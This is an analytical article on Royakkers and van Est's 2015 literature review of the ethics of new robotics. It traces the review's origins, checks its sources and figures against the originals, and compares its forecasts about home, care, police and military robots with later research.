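# Royakkers and van Est's 2015 literature review on new robotics

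## How the review was made and how it led to the book

*A Literature Review on New Robotics* (2015), by Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est, surveys what robots outside the factory can do, which ethical questions they raise and what politicians should debate. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* published it online on 9 April 2015. The 22-page review covers the home, health care, traffic, the police and the army, which explains its subtitle, "Automation from Love to War".

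The engineer Joseph Engelberger founded the first robot company in 1956, and his Unimate, the first industrial robot, went into use at a General Motors car plant in 1961. Engelberger also wanted robots in services and hospitals, and in 1966 he had a Unimate pour beer and conduct a band on television. Royakkers, Floortje Daemen and van Est write in *Overal robots* ("Robots everywhere", 2012), the Dutch study from which the review grew, that robot researchers embraced the idea only in the mid-1990s. Governments then took it up too. South Korea's information ministry expected every family to own a robot by 2020, Japan's economics ministry forecast a home market of about 48 billion euros in 2025, and the United States launched a National Robotics Initiative in June 2011.

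Royakkers, born in 1967, studied mathematics, philosophy and law and wrote his doctoral thesis on the logic of legal norms. When the review appeared, he was associate professor of ethics and technology at Eindhoven University of Technology and had just finished leading a five-year research programme on the moral fitness of military personnel. Van Est has a background in applied physics and political science. He coordinated research in the technology assessment division of the Rathenau Institute in The Hague, a Dutch centre for research and debate on science, technology and society.

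Technology assessment studies what a technology may do to society while people can still steer it, in order to inform politicians and the public. Jan Staman, director of the Rathenau Instituut, gave the Dutch study this task in his preface: to recognise and weigh the opportunities and risks of robots as early as possible. The institute then acted on the result by publishing a short message, *Robotrevolutie vraagt om actie* ("Robot revolution calls for action", 2012), which urged politicians and policymakers to respond at once. It argued that the Netherlands could profit most from robots once the country knew which tasks it wanted to give them and which it did not.

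The review keeps this practical bent. For each of the five domains the authors set themselves three questions:

1. What is technically possible now, and what will probably become possible in the medium and long term?
2. Which ethical questions follow, in the shorter and the longer term?
3. Which regulatory issues follow from those, and so what should the public discuss and politicians put on the agenda?

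The authors took the review's questions almost word for word from the Dutch study. In 2012 they asked which social and normative questions would arise "according to experts", but in 2015 they dropped that phrase and asked which ethical questions the new robotics raises. The older wording describes the contents better, because the answers still come from the scholars, engineers and journalists whom the authors chose to read.

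### New robotics, strong AI and the loop

Royakkers and van Est use "new robotics" to mean robots that work outside the factory, in unstructured surroundings and among people. In 2012, Royakkers and colleagues defined these as intelligent, usually networked machines that perform physical actions with some autonomy, in a complex environment and a changing social practice. They rejected the International Federation of Robotics' provisional definition of a "service robot" because it included usefulness to human well-being, and a study looking for drawbacks as well as benefits cannot define its subject as beneficial.

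Engineers can keep people away from a factory robot and program its every movement in advance, but they can do neither for a robot in a street or a bedroom. Such a robot therefore needs sensors to detect people and things, software to decide how to respond, and hardware to act. It usually needs a network as well. An American drone over Afghanistan, for instance, depended on the Global Positioning System and needed four of its satellites to determine where it was. Royakkers and van Est write that robotics has given the Internet "senses and hands and feet".

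In practice, Royakkers and van Est are loose about what counts as robotics. Their review includes the Wii and the Kinect, two game systems that respond to a player's movements, among "simple" robotics technologies, though neither performs a physical task of its own. This matters when scoring the review's forecasts, because one of the more confident ones, that home automation and remote care would break through within a decade, concerns systems that can work without any robot.

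Two ambitions drive new robotics, according to Royakkers and van Est. Engineers want machines that can move and act autonomously in unstructured surroundings, and machines that can behave socially and make moral decisions. The review uses "strong AI" for the view that this may become technically possible within a few decades, which Royakkers and van Est find "highly doubtful". The Dutch study uses the term more broadly, for the view that people can fully understand human intelligence by means of computers and can build machines that think, reason and have emotions, and that these machines will eventually be cleverer and more morally sensitive than their makers. It contrasts this with "weak AI", in which machines carry out specific intelligent tasks to support a human user.

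The review promises to be sober and "non-speculative", but it spends time on a view its authors reject because a forecast can attract funding, and so affect what laboratories work on, even if it is wrong. In the Dutch study they point to Japan, where the ambition of building a multifunctional humanoid had proved good at attracting public funds for basic research, and to the American army, which was investing billions to move towards autonomous robot forces.

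The doubt dates from 2012, since the sentence in the review closely follows one in the Dutch study. It grew stronger afterwards. The closing chapter of *Just Ordinary Robots* (Royakkers and van Est, 2016) has a section on the "Influential Strong AI Pipe Dream" alongside one on the "Successful and Pragmatic Weak AI Approach". The doubt was based on the technology of the time. Among the most advanced conversation programs in the Dutch study is Cleverbot, which produced its replies from earlier answers that people had given to similar questions. Large language models have since made that evidence out of date, and the few decades have not yet passed.

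The remaining terms describe how people and machines divide work. The "loop" is the technical system that carries out a task. Usually, a person "in the loop" decides each action, a person "on the loop" only monitors and can step in, and when people are "out of the loop" the machine acts alone. The authors use "on the loop" more loosely. In 2012 they used "man on the loop" for cases where a system increasingly advises its operator on what to do. In the review, which contains no formal definitions, the phrase covers both advice and monitoring.

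A system that advises leaves the action to a person, whereas a system that a person monitors acts unless that person stops it, which makes it harder to say who made the decision. The review's main observation about the coming years, that cars and military robots are moving from in the loop to on the loop, could therefore mean either a modest change or a large one. In care, the review describes a different shift, in which a nurse who used to work at the bedside with little technology enters a loop for the first time when care is given remotely.

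### A selection without a recorded search

Royakkers and van Est describe their method in one sentence, as a "comprehensive literature review" meant to pick out "the most relevant articles" about each domain's robots and the ethical questions around them. They don't name any databases, search terms or period, or give a rule for including or rejecting publications.

The Dutch study does not fill the gap, because its closing note on how the book came about lists people and tasks but no searches. The note does correct the chronology. The review dates the research to 2011 and 2012, but Royakkers and colleagues record that Martijntje Smits led the institute's robot project from January 2008 until September 2011. Smits and Michiel Besters researched the police chapter and helped to write it, and Remke Klapwijk and Andreas Ligtvoet did the preliminary research on home robots and robot cars. Several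 people whom the review does not list as authors therefore did part of the reading behind it, over a period of years, and nobody recorded whether they applied the same standard.

In a systematic review, by contrast, the reviewers set a question, a protocol and criteria for relevance before they search. They report the databases and exact search terms they used. Usually two people screen the results independently. The reviewers then report how many records they found, how many they dropped at each step, and why, and they judge the quality of the remaining studies. Another team can repeat the search and find out whether the reviewers excluded a missing paper or never saw it.

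The lack of all this perhaps matters less for the ethical arguments than it would in medicine. Reviewers of drug trials can pool results, but nobody can average an objection to care robots with a defence of them, and a good argument counts even if only one philosopher has made it. Still, readers cannot tell how widely each view is held. When the authors write that "other ethicists" accept care robots under certain conditions, these could be a majority or a handful. The problem is more serious for factual claims. For example, the statement that 57 per cent of consumers worldwide trust autonomous cars goes back to a press release by Cisco, a maker of network equipment. Under a stated rule on the quality of sources, the authors would have had to defend that choice or drop it.

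The reference list shows that the 2015 update added few recent sources. Nine of the list's 111 entries are dated 2013 or later, and one of those, a newspaper piece on sex robots, may be dated 2015 only because the authors consulted it that year. Five of the nine are about drone strikes or autonomous weapons, and just one, Aimee van Wynsberghe's article on the design of care robots, is from an academic journal. The full list mixes scholarship with about twenty news, magazine or web pieces, and the source for a much-quoted remark on robots as "perfect prostitutes" is a thread on the web forum PinoyExchange. The review is best read as a survey of the literature up to about 2012, with some later additions on military drones.

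Royakkers and van Est write that their review provides "the first overview of studies" on the ethics of new robotics "based on some key characteristics" of it. If this meant the first survey of robot ethics, it would be wrong, as their own references show. In 2008 Veruggio and Operto published a 26-page chapter on the social and ethical implications of robotics in the *Springer Handbook of Robotics*, and Nagenborg and colleagues published an article on ethical regulations for robots in Europe. The review cites these works only for details, namely the risk that robots dehumanise care and the remote control of police robots, and does not discuss either work as a predecessor.

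The claim is more plausible but less significant if it covers only the arrangement, meaning the seven key characteristics the authors use to compare robots across all domains. Even this arrangement had a precedent, because the opening chapter of the Dutch study already lists social "key characteristics", including robots as an information technology, their lifelike bodies and their degree of autonomy.

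### From the Dutch study to the book

Much of the review is a condensed translation of the Dutch study. The passage on the two engineering ambitions, for example, comes from that study's last chapter. Both texts end with the view that even a robot that plays the trumpet very well should never take over the Last Post, the daily ceremony at Ypres for the dead of the First World War.

Some details changed between the 2012 Dutch study and the review. In the Dutch study, Royakkers and colleagues credited the retired Dutch general Kees Homan with calling the robotisation of the army the greatest revolution in the armed forces since the atom bomb. The review attributes the same words, in quotation marks, to Peter Singer, the American author of *Wired for War*. According to the Dutch study, Bill Gates expected a "smart mobile device" in every household by 2025. According to the review, he predicted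 a robot in every home by 2015, although both cite the same 2007 article. It is safer to check the original source before using either statement.

The shortened review also omits most of the material on Dutch politics. The Dutch study discusses the defence ministry's principle of "robots, unless" and complains that nobody had worked out the "unless". It asks whether cheaper drones, rather than the Joint Strike Fighter, might replace the F-16. It also proposes an experimental zone, on a Japanese model, in which the state would act as guarantor for various risks of robot trials, and recommends an international ban on autonomous armed robots. None of these proposals appears in the review, which is meant for a wider audience and discusses Europe and the United States.

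*Just Ordinary Robots* followed the review within months. *Robotisation should not lead to dehumanization*, an October 2015 article in the Eindhoven university magazine Cursor, dates the book to September 2015, while the library record gives 2016. In the foreword, Frans Brom, then head of technology assessment at the Rathenau Institute, calls the book an "updated and drastically revised version" of the Dutch study. The English review therefore came between the Dutch study and the book, and was not the book's only source. Royakkers and van Est must have worked on the review and the book at about the same time, because their biographies at the end of the review already list the book and its publisher.

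| | Dutch study (2012) | Review (2015) | Book (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of domains | home, care, traffic, police, army | the same | home, care, civil and police drones, cars, army |
| Police | a chapter of about 25 pages | less than two pages | part of a chapter of about 50 pages on drones |
| Closing chapter or section | four parts, the last an afterword | seven headings, then an epilogue | seven headings in the same order, then an epilogue |
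| Interviews | six, all with people working in the Netherlands | none | six, four of them with researchers working abroad |

The closing chapter is the book's clearest link to the review. Royakkers and van Est organise it by the review's seven headings, with small changes of wording, whereas the Dutch study ends with technology, social and ethical issues, governance and an afterword. The article and the book are so close together that it is impossible to say which one they devised the scheme for.

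The police material changed most between the review and the book. In the review it is the shortest of the five domain sections and covers surveillance, explosives disposal and the prospect of armed police robots. The corresponding chapter of the book opens with Amazon's plan for drone delivery, then covers hobby flying, journalism and farming before law enforcement. Long parts on air safety, privacy and American and European regulation follow. Police ground robots still get a few pages, under the heading "Robocops". By 2015 the authors evidently no longer saw drones as only a police matter.

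The Dutch study already included six interviews, and two of the interviewees, the rehabilitation professor Hans Rietman and the police innovation manager Mark Wiebes, also appear in the book. Four new interviewees made the book more international: the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith and the physicist and peace researcher Jürgen Altmann.

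The idea of "rationalisation" developed from text to text. In the opening chapter of the Dutch study, it mostly means that people adapt their surroundings so that a robot can function there. In the review, Royakkers and van Est draw on the sociologist George Ritzer to broaden it into a general account of robotisation, in which people reorganise a practice for efficiency and control so that it depends less on people. The book has a section on this, followed by one on the "irrationality of rationality". Royakkers and van Est then wrote a separate essay on the idea, *Robotisation as Rationalisation* (2016). In its first note they trace the argument to the book, and in the essay they warn that rationalisation can reduce people's freedom and lead to dehumanisation as well as bring benefits.

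### Reception

OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, counted 171 citations of the review by August 2026, or about fifteen a year. The review is free to read and in English, which probably helped, since few robotics researchers can read the Dutch study. The count doesn't show how many of those papers engage with the review's arguments and how many only cite it for the statement that robots are leaving the factory. Published reviews of the book are hard to find, and bookshops' pages largely repeat Brom's foreword.

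The review's longest domain section is about the army, and it contains the review's most insistent call for international debate. When the book came out, however, Royakkers told Cursor that although an arms race with autonomous fighting robots seriously worried him, he expected the greatest danger to come from robots in the home. He said people might lose some of their social skills through the convenient company of care robots, sex robots and companion robots.

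## Robots in the home and in elderly care

Royakkers named the home as the place of greatest danger, referring to robots that keep people company. He and van Est expected little from robots that do housework.

### Housework

Royakkers and van Est start with the engineer Meredith Thring's 1964 prediction that a robot would do most household tasks by about 1984. Thring thought developing it would take ten years and five million dollars. Half a century later, shops sold only what Royakkers and van Est call "one trick ponies", such as robots that vacuum, mow the lawn or clean windows.

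Royakkers and van Est gave two reasons for expecting no general-purpose home robot in the short or medium term. First, housework requires many common-sense decisions for which "no fixed algorithms exist", which they regarded as a fundamental limitation that time and money alone would not remove. They cited a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that took 25 minutes to fold one towel. Second, owners have to adapt their homes to the robot. Sung and colleagues found in 2008 that almost all users of a robot vacuum cleaner had reorganised their homes for it, typically by hiding cables, taking up deep-pile carpets and moving furniture. Researchers call this "roombarization", after the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Because people tend to lose interest in devices that demand too many changes, Royakkers and van Est thought it unlikely that households would take up even these simple cleaners "in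 droves".

The last of these forecasts has proved the least accurate. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, had sold more than 40 million home robots by 2022, so having to pick cables up off the floor evidently deterred fewer people than Royakkers and van Est expected.

The towel example was already dated in 2015. The University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) explains why the early method was slow. The robot matched every pixel in two camera images to build a three-dimensional map of the cloth. Each match took two or three seconds, but the robot needed many viewpoints, so it could spend five minutes finding one corner before starting on the second. By June 2011, Pieter Abbeel and his students had stopped using this map. Their new program used only the lowest point of the cloth when one gripper held it up, and its outline when two grippers did. It started with a hypothesis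 for every type of garment and every point where the robot might be holding it, and compared each hypothesis with a model of how cloth hangs. The robot then grasped the garment repeatedly, and the program discarded the hypotheses that did not fit until one was left.

Engineers have since worked around the missing algorithms by training "vision-language-action" models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements without hand-written rules for folding. The American company Physical Intelligence trains its model on human demonstrations, then on corrections from a human coach, and finally on the robot's own attempts. It reports that the robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for hours without interruption. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the paper on this model, covers eleven kinds of laundry, including towels. Its strictest laundry test gives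 the robot 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, but always uses the same shirt, laid flat at the start. For *DeMaVLA* (2026), a model that folds shirts, skirts, trousers and towels, researchers used only 37 hours of recorded folding, including three hours of towels, in addition to more general training.

Reliability is harder to achieve. In *FoldBack*, Zhuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks whether a grasp has held. If it has slipped, the robot returns to the position before the grasp and tries a different spot. Across 33 real garments, it folded successfully in 75.2 per cent of trials, against 45.7 per cent for the best earlier method. That is a large improvement, but a household would still have to refold about one garment in four.

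The products on offer in 2026 are at a similar stage. The best known is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, describes it as soft and slow, able to work for four hours per charge, and still in need of human help. 1X planned the first deliveries for the end of 2026 but, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, had not specified which tasks NEO would do without assistance. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, similarly writes that NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force but cannot make up for unreliable autonomy.

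Others are further behind or smaller in scale. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported that Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its humanoid Optimus until late 2027 because of trouble with the robot's hands, durability and AI. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics hires out humanoid cleaners for 30 dollars an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 households. The machines cost 50,000 dollars each to make, and experts told CBS News, in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, that wider adoption would take years. Prices are falling for the cheapest robots. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, describes the Nori A3, which owners can train themselves. Its maker planned a second batch of just 100.

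The review was therefore right about the outcome for more than a decade, but its argument for a fundamental limit has not held up. Royakkers and van Est assumed that robots could not do a task without a fixed algorithm. Robots now learn such tasks from examples, and the remaining engineering problem is to make them fail less often.

NEO also raises a privacy problem for household robots, whereas Royakkers and van Est discuss privacy in the home only in relation to care, where sensors watch patients. The home robots of 2026 cannot yet do all the work alone. When NEO does not know a task, a company employee can supervise it remotely at scheduled times, and 1X's *NEO* page gives laundry as an example. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota* ("They recorded a video about the robot's hands"), notes that this raises doubts about residents' privacy. A cleaner also sees the contents of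 a home, but does not usually send pictures of them to an employer.

### What Bill Gates predicted

The review contrasts its own caution with a forecast it attributes to Gates, that there would be a robot in every home by 2015. The Dutch study gives the year as 2025. Both cite Gates's *A Robot in Every Home* (2007), which makes no such prediction for either year.

Gates imagined robotic devices becoming a nearly ubiquitous part of daily life, but he set no deadline and wrote that nobody could say when, "or even if", the young industry would reach critical mass. He also reported that South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home there by 2013, and that the Japanese Robot Association expected the world market for personal robots to exceed 50 billion dollars a year by 2025. The Dutch study probably took the year 2025 from the Japanese forecast, which is about sales. There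 is no obvious source for the year 2015.

The misquotation is also unfair to Gates because he expected most home robots to be specialised devices that would look nothing like humanoids and that people would probably not even call robots. The single-task machines that the review cites to refute him are close to what he predicted.

### Companions and the argument about imitation

Royakkers and van Est were more optimistic about entertainment robots, because a toy has no set task to complete, such as cleaning a floor. A robot dog only has to invite play, and its owner supplies much of the rest through anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits and behaviour to things that are not human. People have attributed feelings and even a moral status to robots such as AIBO, Sony's mechanical dog, and designers deliberately use this tendency.

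Royakkers and van Est expected social robots to remain "fads and gadgets" for about ten years, because the available ones were predictable and soon became boring. They thought it would take decades to build a robot that could hold a high-level dialogue, recognise and express feelings, learn social skills and maintain a relationship. Large language models made such dialogue possible in less than a decade, but people mostly use them on a phone or computer. Many of the worries they raised about robot companions now apply to software without a body.

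Those worries rest on different arguments. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to imitation itself. He argues that a robot that displays affection suggests an emotional connection it cannot give, and fears that "we will mistake our creations for what they are not". In the 2002 article that the review quotes, he argued that owners of robot pets benefit significantly only if they systematically delude themselves about the relationship. This is a moral objection, so it would stand even if every owner were happier. Its premise is open to doubt, however, because readers weep over characters in novels without believing that they exist, and an owner might enjoy a robot dog in the same way. The objection is much stronger for small children and people with dementia, who may be unable to keep in mind that the affection is simulated. Noel and Amanda Sharkey are concerned about children's development,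 and fear that robot nannies could damage emotional and social growth and cause problems with bonding.

Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers, argues that robots offer company without demands, and that "dependence on a robot presents itself as risk free". She predicts that someone who gets used to this may find real people overwhelming, and that a child who grows up with perfectly agreeable friends may never learn to cope with difficult ones. She sees the sex robot as a symbol of the danger that people will stop making the effort that human relationships require. The review calls this outcome "de-socialisation".

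Dylan Evans argues that friendship between people and robots is impossible because friendship is conditional. People want a friend who will not let them down, yet they lose interest in anyone who is completely devoted to them. Evans adds that people can truly care about a robot only if it can suffer. Royakkers and van Est therefore ask whether anyone should build such a robot and whether it would have rights.

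Royakkers and van Est present Turkle's and Evans's views together without noting that they conflict. If Evans is right that complete devotion bores people, they will tire of an undemanding robot companion before it can spoil them for human company, whereas Turkle's view implies that they will not tire of it. Only evidence about use over time can settle this, and Royakkers and van Est call the fears of lost social skills "speculations" because so little research existed.

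More research exists now, mostly on chatbots. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. One of their studies followed people for a week and found that the relief recurred from day to day. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues reported a longer, four-week experiment with 981 participants. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The people who used the chatbot most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank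 at high levels of use.

The second result doesn't clearly support Turkle, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Four weeks is also too short to show whether anyone loses a social skill, and neither study covers children growing up with a robot. The evidence does undermine the idea that artificial company cannot comfort adults at all.

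### Sex robots and the law

Royakkers and van Est mostly collect conjectures about sex robots. David Levy, who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots*, hoped that they would help to end sex slavery and the trafficking of women. Robots feel no pain and cannot be trafficked as victims, so traffickers would lose business if clients chose robots instead of prostitutes. But clients might use both, or robots might increase overall demand, and the review notes that research is lacking. Royakkers and van Est also report the worry that sex with machines would make sex itself mechanical. In the review's summary table they expect a "slow introduction", but a few months later Royakkers told Cursor that sex robots would become a hype within a matter of years.

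Royakkers and van Est write that no country had made sex with child-like robots a criminal offence, and that national legislators or the European Commission would have to create a legal framework to prohibit it. Several legislatures have since acted, usually by banning child-like sex dolls rather than sex with them. Australia made possessing one a federal crime in 2019, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and Florida passed a ban the same year. Germany followed in July 2021 with section 184l of its criminal code, which sets prison terms of up to five years for making or selling such dolls and up to three for buying or owning one. The German provision applies to a bodily replica of a child and the Australian one to a doll or other object, so both can cover a robot.

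Royakkers and van Est had asked whether such robots would encourage the sexual abuse of children or reduce it. The German government argued that the dolls could lower users' inhibitions about real abuse. It legislated as a precaution, without studies that could establish whether the dolls increase or reduce abuse.

### Care robots and the shortage of staff

The case for robots in elderly care usually begins with population figures. The review cites a European Commission projection that the share of the European Union's population aged 65 or over would rise from 17 per cent in 2010 to 30 per cent in 2060. Over the same period, life expectancy at birth would rise from 76.6 to 84.6 years for men and from 82.5 to 89.1 years for women. The review also says that one in ten people over 65 will be at least 80, but this figure is far too low. The Commission expected people aged 80 or over to make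 up about 12 per cent of the whole population, or about two in five of those over 65.

Royakkers and van Est argue that robots shift and redistribute care work instead of replacing workers. Developers conclude that robots will have to relieve carers of work, but the review says the claim that robots can solve staff shortages "has no basis in hard evidence". A nurse with a lifting robot has to steer it and anticipate its failures. A nurse who provides care remotely has to diagnose and reassure people through a screen, and teach them to use the equipment. Patients also take on work, such as sending their own measurements to a doctor.

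Royakkers and van Est had little evidence for this. Their main source, a 2008 article by Nelly Oudshoorn, is about monitoring heart patients remotely, not robots. Their summary table also contradicts their text by listing "solving staffing problem" among the expected gains of care robots. In 2012 the Rathenau Instituut had given a more modest reason for the same conclusion, that innovation in care was progressing too laboriously for robots to fill the gap.

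Later research on nursing homes supports the conclusion better than the original source did. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used 2017 data to study Japanese nursing homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff. Because well-run homes might both buy more robots and attract more staff, the economists used differences in subsidies between prefectures to isolate the effect of the robots. Their result suggests that robots can ease a staff shortage after all, by making the job more bearable. The robots in the study were mostly aids for lifting and monitoring, and a robot that could wash and dress a resident by itself might have a different effect.

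The review forecast few care robots before 2025 and much more "domotics", or home automation, which lets carers monitor people remotely and patients upload blood glucose levels or heart readings. Its example of a robot for the home, the French Kompai, had a touch screen and wheels but no arms. It could set up a video call with a doctor, play music or make a shopping list.

### Respect, objectification and control

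Robert and Linda Sparrow rejected care robots outright in 2006. They argued that robots cannot provide the care, companionship or affection that ageing people need, and that offering a robot instead shows a profound lack of respect. They also expected the novelty to wear off and the robot to end up in a corner. Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson agree that a robot cannot be a real friend, but think that one such as Paro, a furry robot seal, may still relieve loneliness. The Sharkeys take a middle position. They warn that being lifted and fed by a machine may make people feel like objects with less control over their lives, but they accept robots that help people to stay in their own homes, provided that this does not undermine their rights and well-being.

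Much of this disagreement depends on what the robot replaces. The Sparrows' argument is most persuasive when a manager buys a robot to cut the time staff spend with residents. It has less force when the person would otherwise be alone, or would rather use a machine than have a stranger help them use the toilet. Royakkers and van Est raise the underlying question of how many minutes of real human contact a person in care is entitled to each day.

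Royakkers and van Est side with the Sharkeys and place most weight on control. People are treated as objects when things are done to them without their say. Someone who decides when the robot comes, what it does and when it stops is using a tool, even if the robot makes the same movements as one that imposes a routine. Royakkers and van Est therefore claim that the more control recipients have, the less likely they are to feel objectified. Following Borenstein and Pearson, they apply the same reasoning to monitoring. Control over the data can strengthen a person's autonomy, so designers should settle from the start what the sensors record, who sees it and how long it is kept.

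This solution is difficult to apply to people with dementia. They may not know that there are sensors in the room, in which case they cannot control them. They may also not know that Paro, the robot seal on their lap, is a machine, yet people with dementia are among its main users.

Controlled trials show that Paro has some effect. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (2013), Hayley Robinson and colleagues followed 40 residents of a New Zealand care home for 12 weeks and found that loneliness fell among those who had sessions with Paro compared with those who did not. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Some received Paro for 15 minutes three times a week over ten weeks, some received the same seal switched off, and the rest had their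 usual care. Residents with the working robot showed more pleasure and, on video, less agitation than those with usual care, although a standard questionnaire found no difference in agitation. The working robot was better than the switched-off seal only at getting people to look and talk.

Borenstein and Pearson were therefore right that a robot can comfort people, but in the larger trial a soft toy provided much of the same benefit, which weakens the case for buying an expensive robot. This result does not address the Sparrows' objection to replacing human care with robots. A trial that adds 15 minutes with a robot seal to normal care also cannot show what happens when a nursing home uses the seal to save on staff.

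## Police and military robots

Royakkers and van Est rely on legal limits to control police surveillance, because a police force cannot give everyone who walks past a camera a say over what it records, as a care home can with its residents. They want clear rules on when officers may collect images, which ones they may keep and for what purpose, and a firm line between monitored public space and private life. They argue that government surveillance without such limits threatens people's rights, but also that a government loses its legitimacy if it cannot keep people safe.

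### Arming a police robot

In 2015, police used robots mainly for surveillance and disarming explosives, and officers controlled them remotely. Police in Virginia had a robot with cameras, chemical sensors and a mechanical arm. In Japan, the 100-kilogram Reborg-Q patrolled shopping malls and airports in trials, recognising the faces of unwanted visitors and alerting human guards. Royakkers and van Est feared that officers who got used to such help would lose skills built up over years and cope less well with serious incidents that no robot could resolve. This is plausible, but their source is a magazine article on British police drones, not a study of officers.

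Royakkers and van Est did not expect autonomous armed police robots in the short or medium term. They were more concerned about American plans for remote-controlled robots with tasers. Neil Davison, an expert on non-lethal weapons, pointed out that such a robot would have to shock a suspect for longer, or repeatedly, until officers arrived to restrain them. Royakkers and van Est wanted politicians to take a position on whether armed police robots were desirable and lawful, compared with other ways of doing the same job.

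In July 2016, police in Dallas attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. They did not wait for elected politicians to decide whether police could use robots this way. In San Francisco, the decision went to elected politicians because California law requires them to approve the police's military equipment. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with robots carrying explosives in extreme cases. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later and prohibited such use for the time being.

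Royakkers and van Est expected the question to arise over robots built to carry a weapon. In both cities it arose over machines that the police already owned for bomb disposal, the least controversial use. Politicians who wait for a police force to order an armed robot may therefore decide too late.

### Sparing soldiers and restraining them

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that it is wrong for military commanders to order a soldier to risk death doing a task that a robot could carry out. He calls this the principle of unnecessary risk. Royakkers and van Est report his conclusion without its conditions. In *Moral Predators* (2010), Strawser applies the principle only to justified military action, and only if the robot does not significantly reduce what the soldiers can do. He defends remote-controlled aircraft but not weapons that select their own targets.

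Royakkers and van Est add that robots could protect civilians too. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of enemy fire, and on one raid they mistook a convoy of refugees for Serbian tanks and bombed it. An unmanned aircraft could have flown lower and given its operator a better view. A soldier searching a house has a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a resident, whereas someone operating a robot can hold fire until a person shoots at the robot. This makes restraint less risky for soldiers, but commanders still have to order it.

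The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that autonomous robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. Engineers can give it better sensors than human eyes and leave out fear and anger. It would also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin says this probably played a part when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations, and that its presence might deter some.

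Robots could have these advantages one day, but Arkin lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve. Royakkers stresses this difficulty in *War without humans*, an interview Technologist published after the review. He says sensors may detect a man, but a machine would have to understand the man's intentions to know whether he is a fighter, and insurgents often look like everyone else.

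Arkin partly concedes this. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he expects ethical robots to work first in narrow situations in wars between states, not in campaigns against insurgents. Yet his main evidence that soldiers need replacing comes from the American campaign against insurgents in Iraq, the kind of war in which his robots would be least able to help.

### What American soldiers in Iraq reported

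That evidence is a survey known as MHAT IV, which Royakkers and van Est also use. A team assessed the mental health of soldiers and Marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006 (Department of Defense, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings*, 2008). The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General reported the results in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), and Arkin copied the main findings on ethics into his article. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives more detailed figures for the 1,320 soldiers, and the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* gives the figures on torture. Several of the review's figures do not match those in these sources.

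| Royakkers and van Est's version | Survey result | Source for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half of soldiers believed in treating civilians with respect | 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines | Arkin |
| A third would allow the torture of civilians to save a colleague | 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade | Los Angeles Times |
| 10% had abused civilians | About 10% had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged property, without need | Arkin |
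| 12% thought that Iraqi citizens could count as rebels | 17% would treat all noncombatants as insurgents | Arkin |
| Less than 10% would report their unit for failing to follow fighting orders | 36% of soldiers would report a unit member for violating the rules of engagement, and 37% for not following general orders | Warner and colleagues |

The most serious error is in the last row, where Royakkers and van Est make soldiers seem about a quarter as willing to report a breach as they were. The figure of "less than 10%" probably comes from a different finding, that just under 10 per cent of soldiers and Marines said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission.

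They also write that anger and revenge after the loss of a fellow soldier doubled the abuse of civilians, a claim that Royakkers repeated to Technologist. The survey found separately that angry soldiers were about twice as likely to behave unethically as those with little anger, and that losing a team member was associated with more violations. Arkin's list does not include the size of that second increase.

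Some of the review's mistakes make soldiers look better, since the true figures for torture and for treating everyone as an insurgent are higher than those it gives. Even with the mistakes corrected, the picture is not reassuring, as only 44 per cent of soldiers said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. But the troops were under unusual strain. According to the Sun Journal, 62 per cent of the soldiers and 66 per cent of the Marines knew someone who had been seriously hurt or killed, or had a casualty in their own team.

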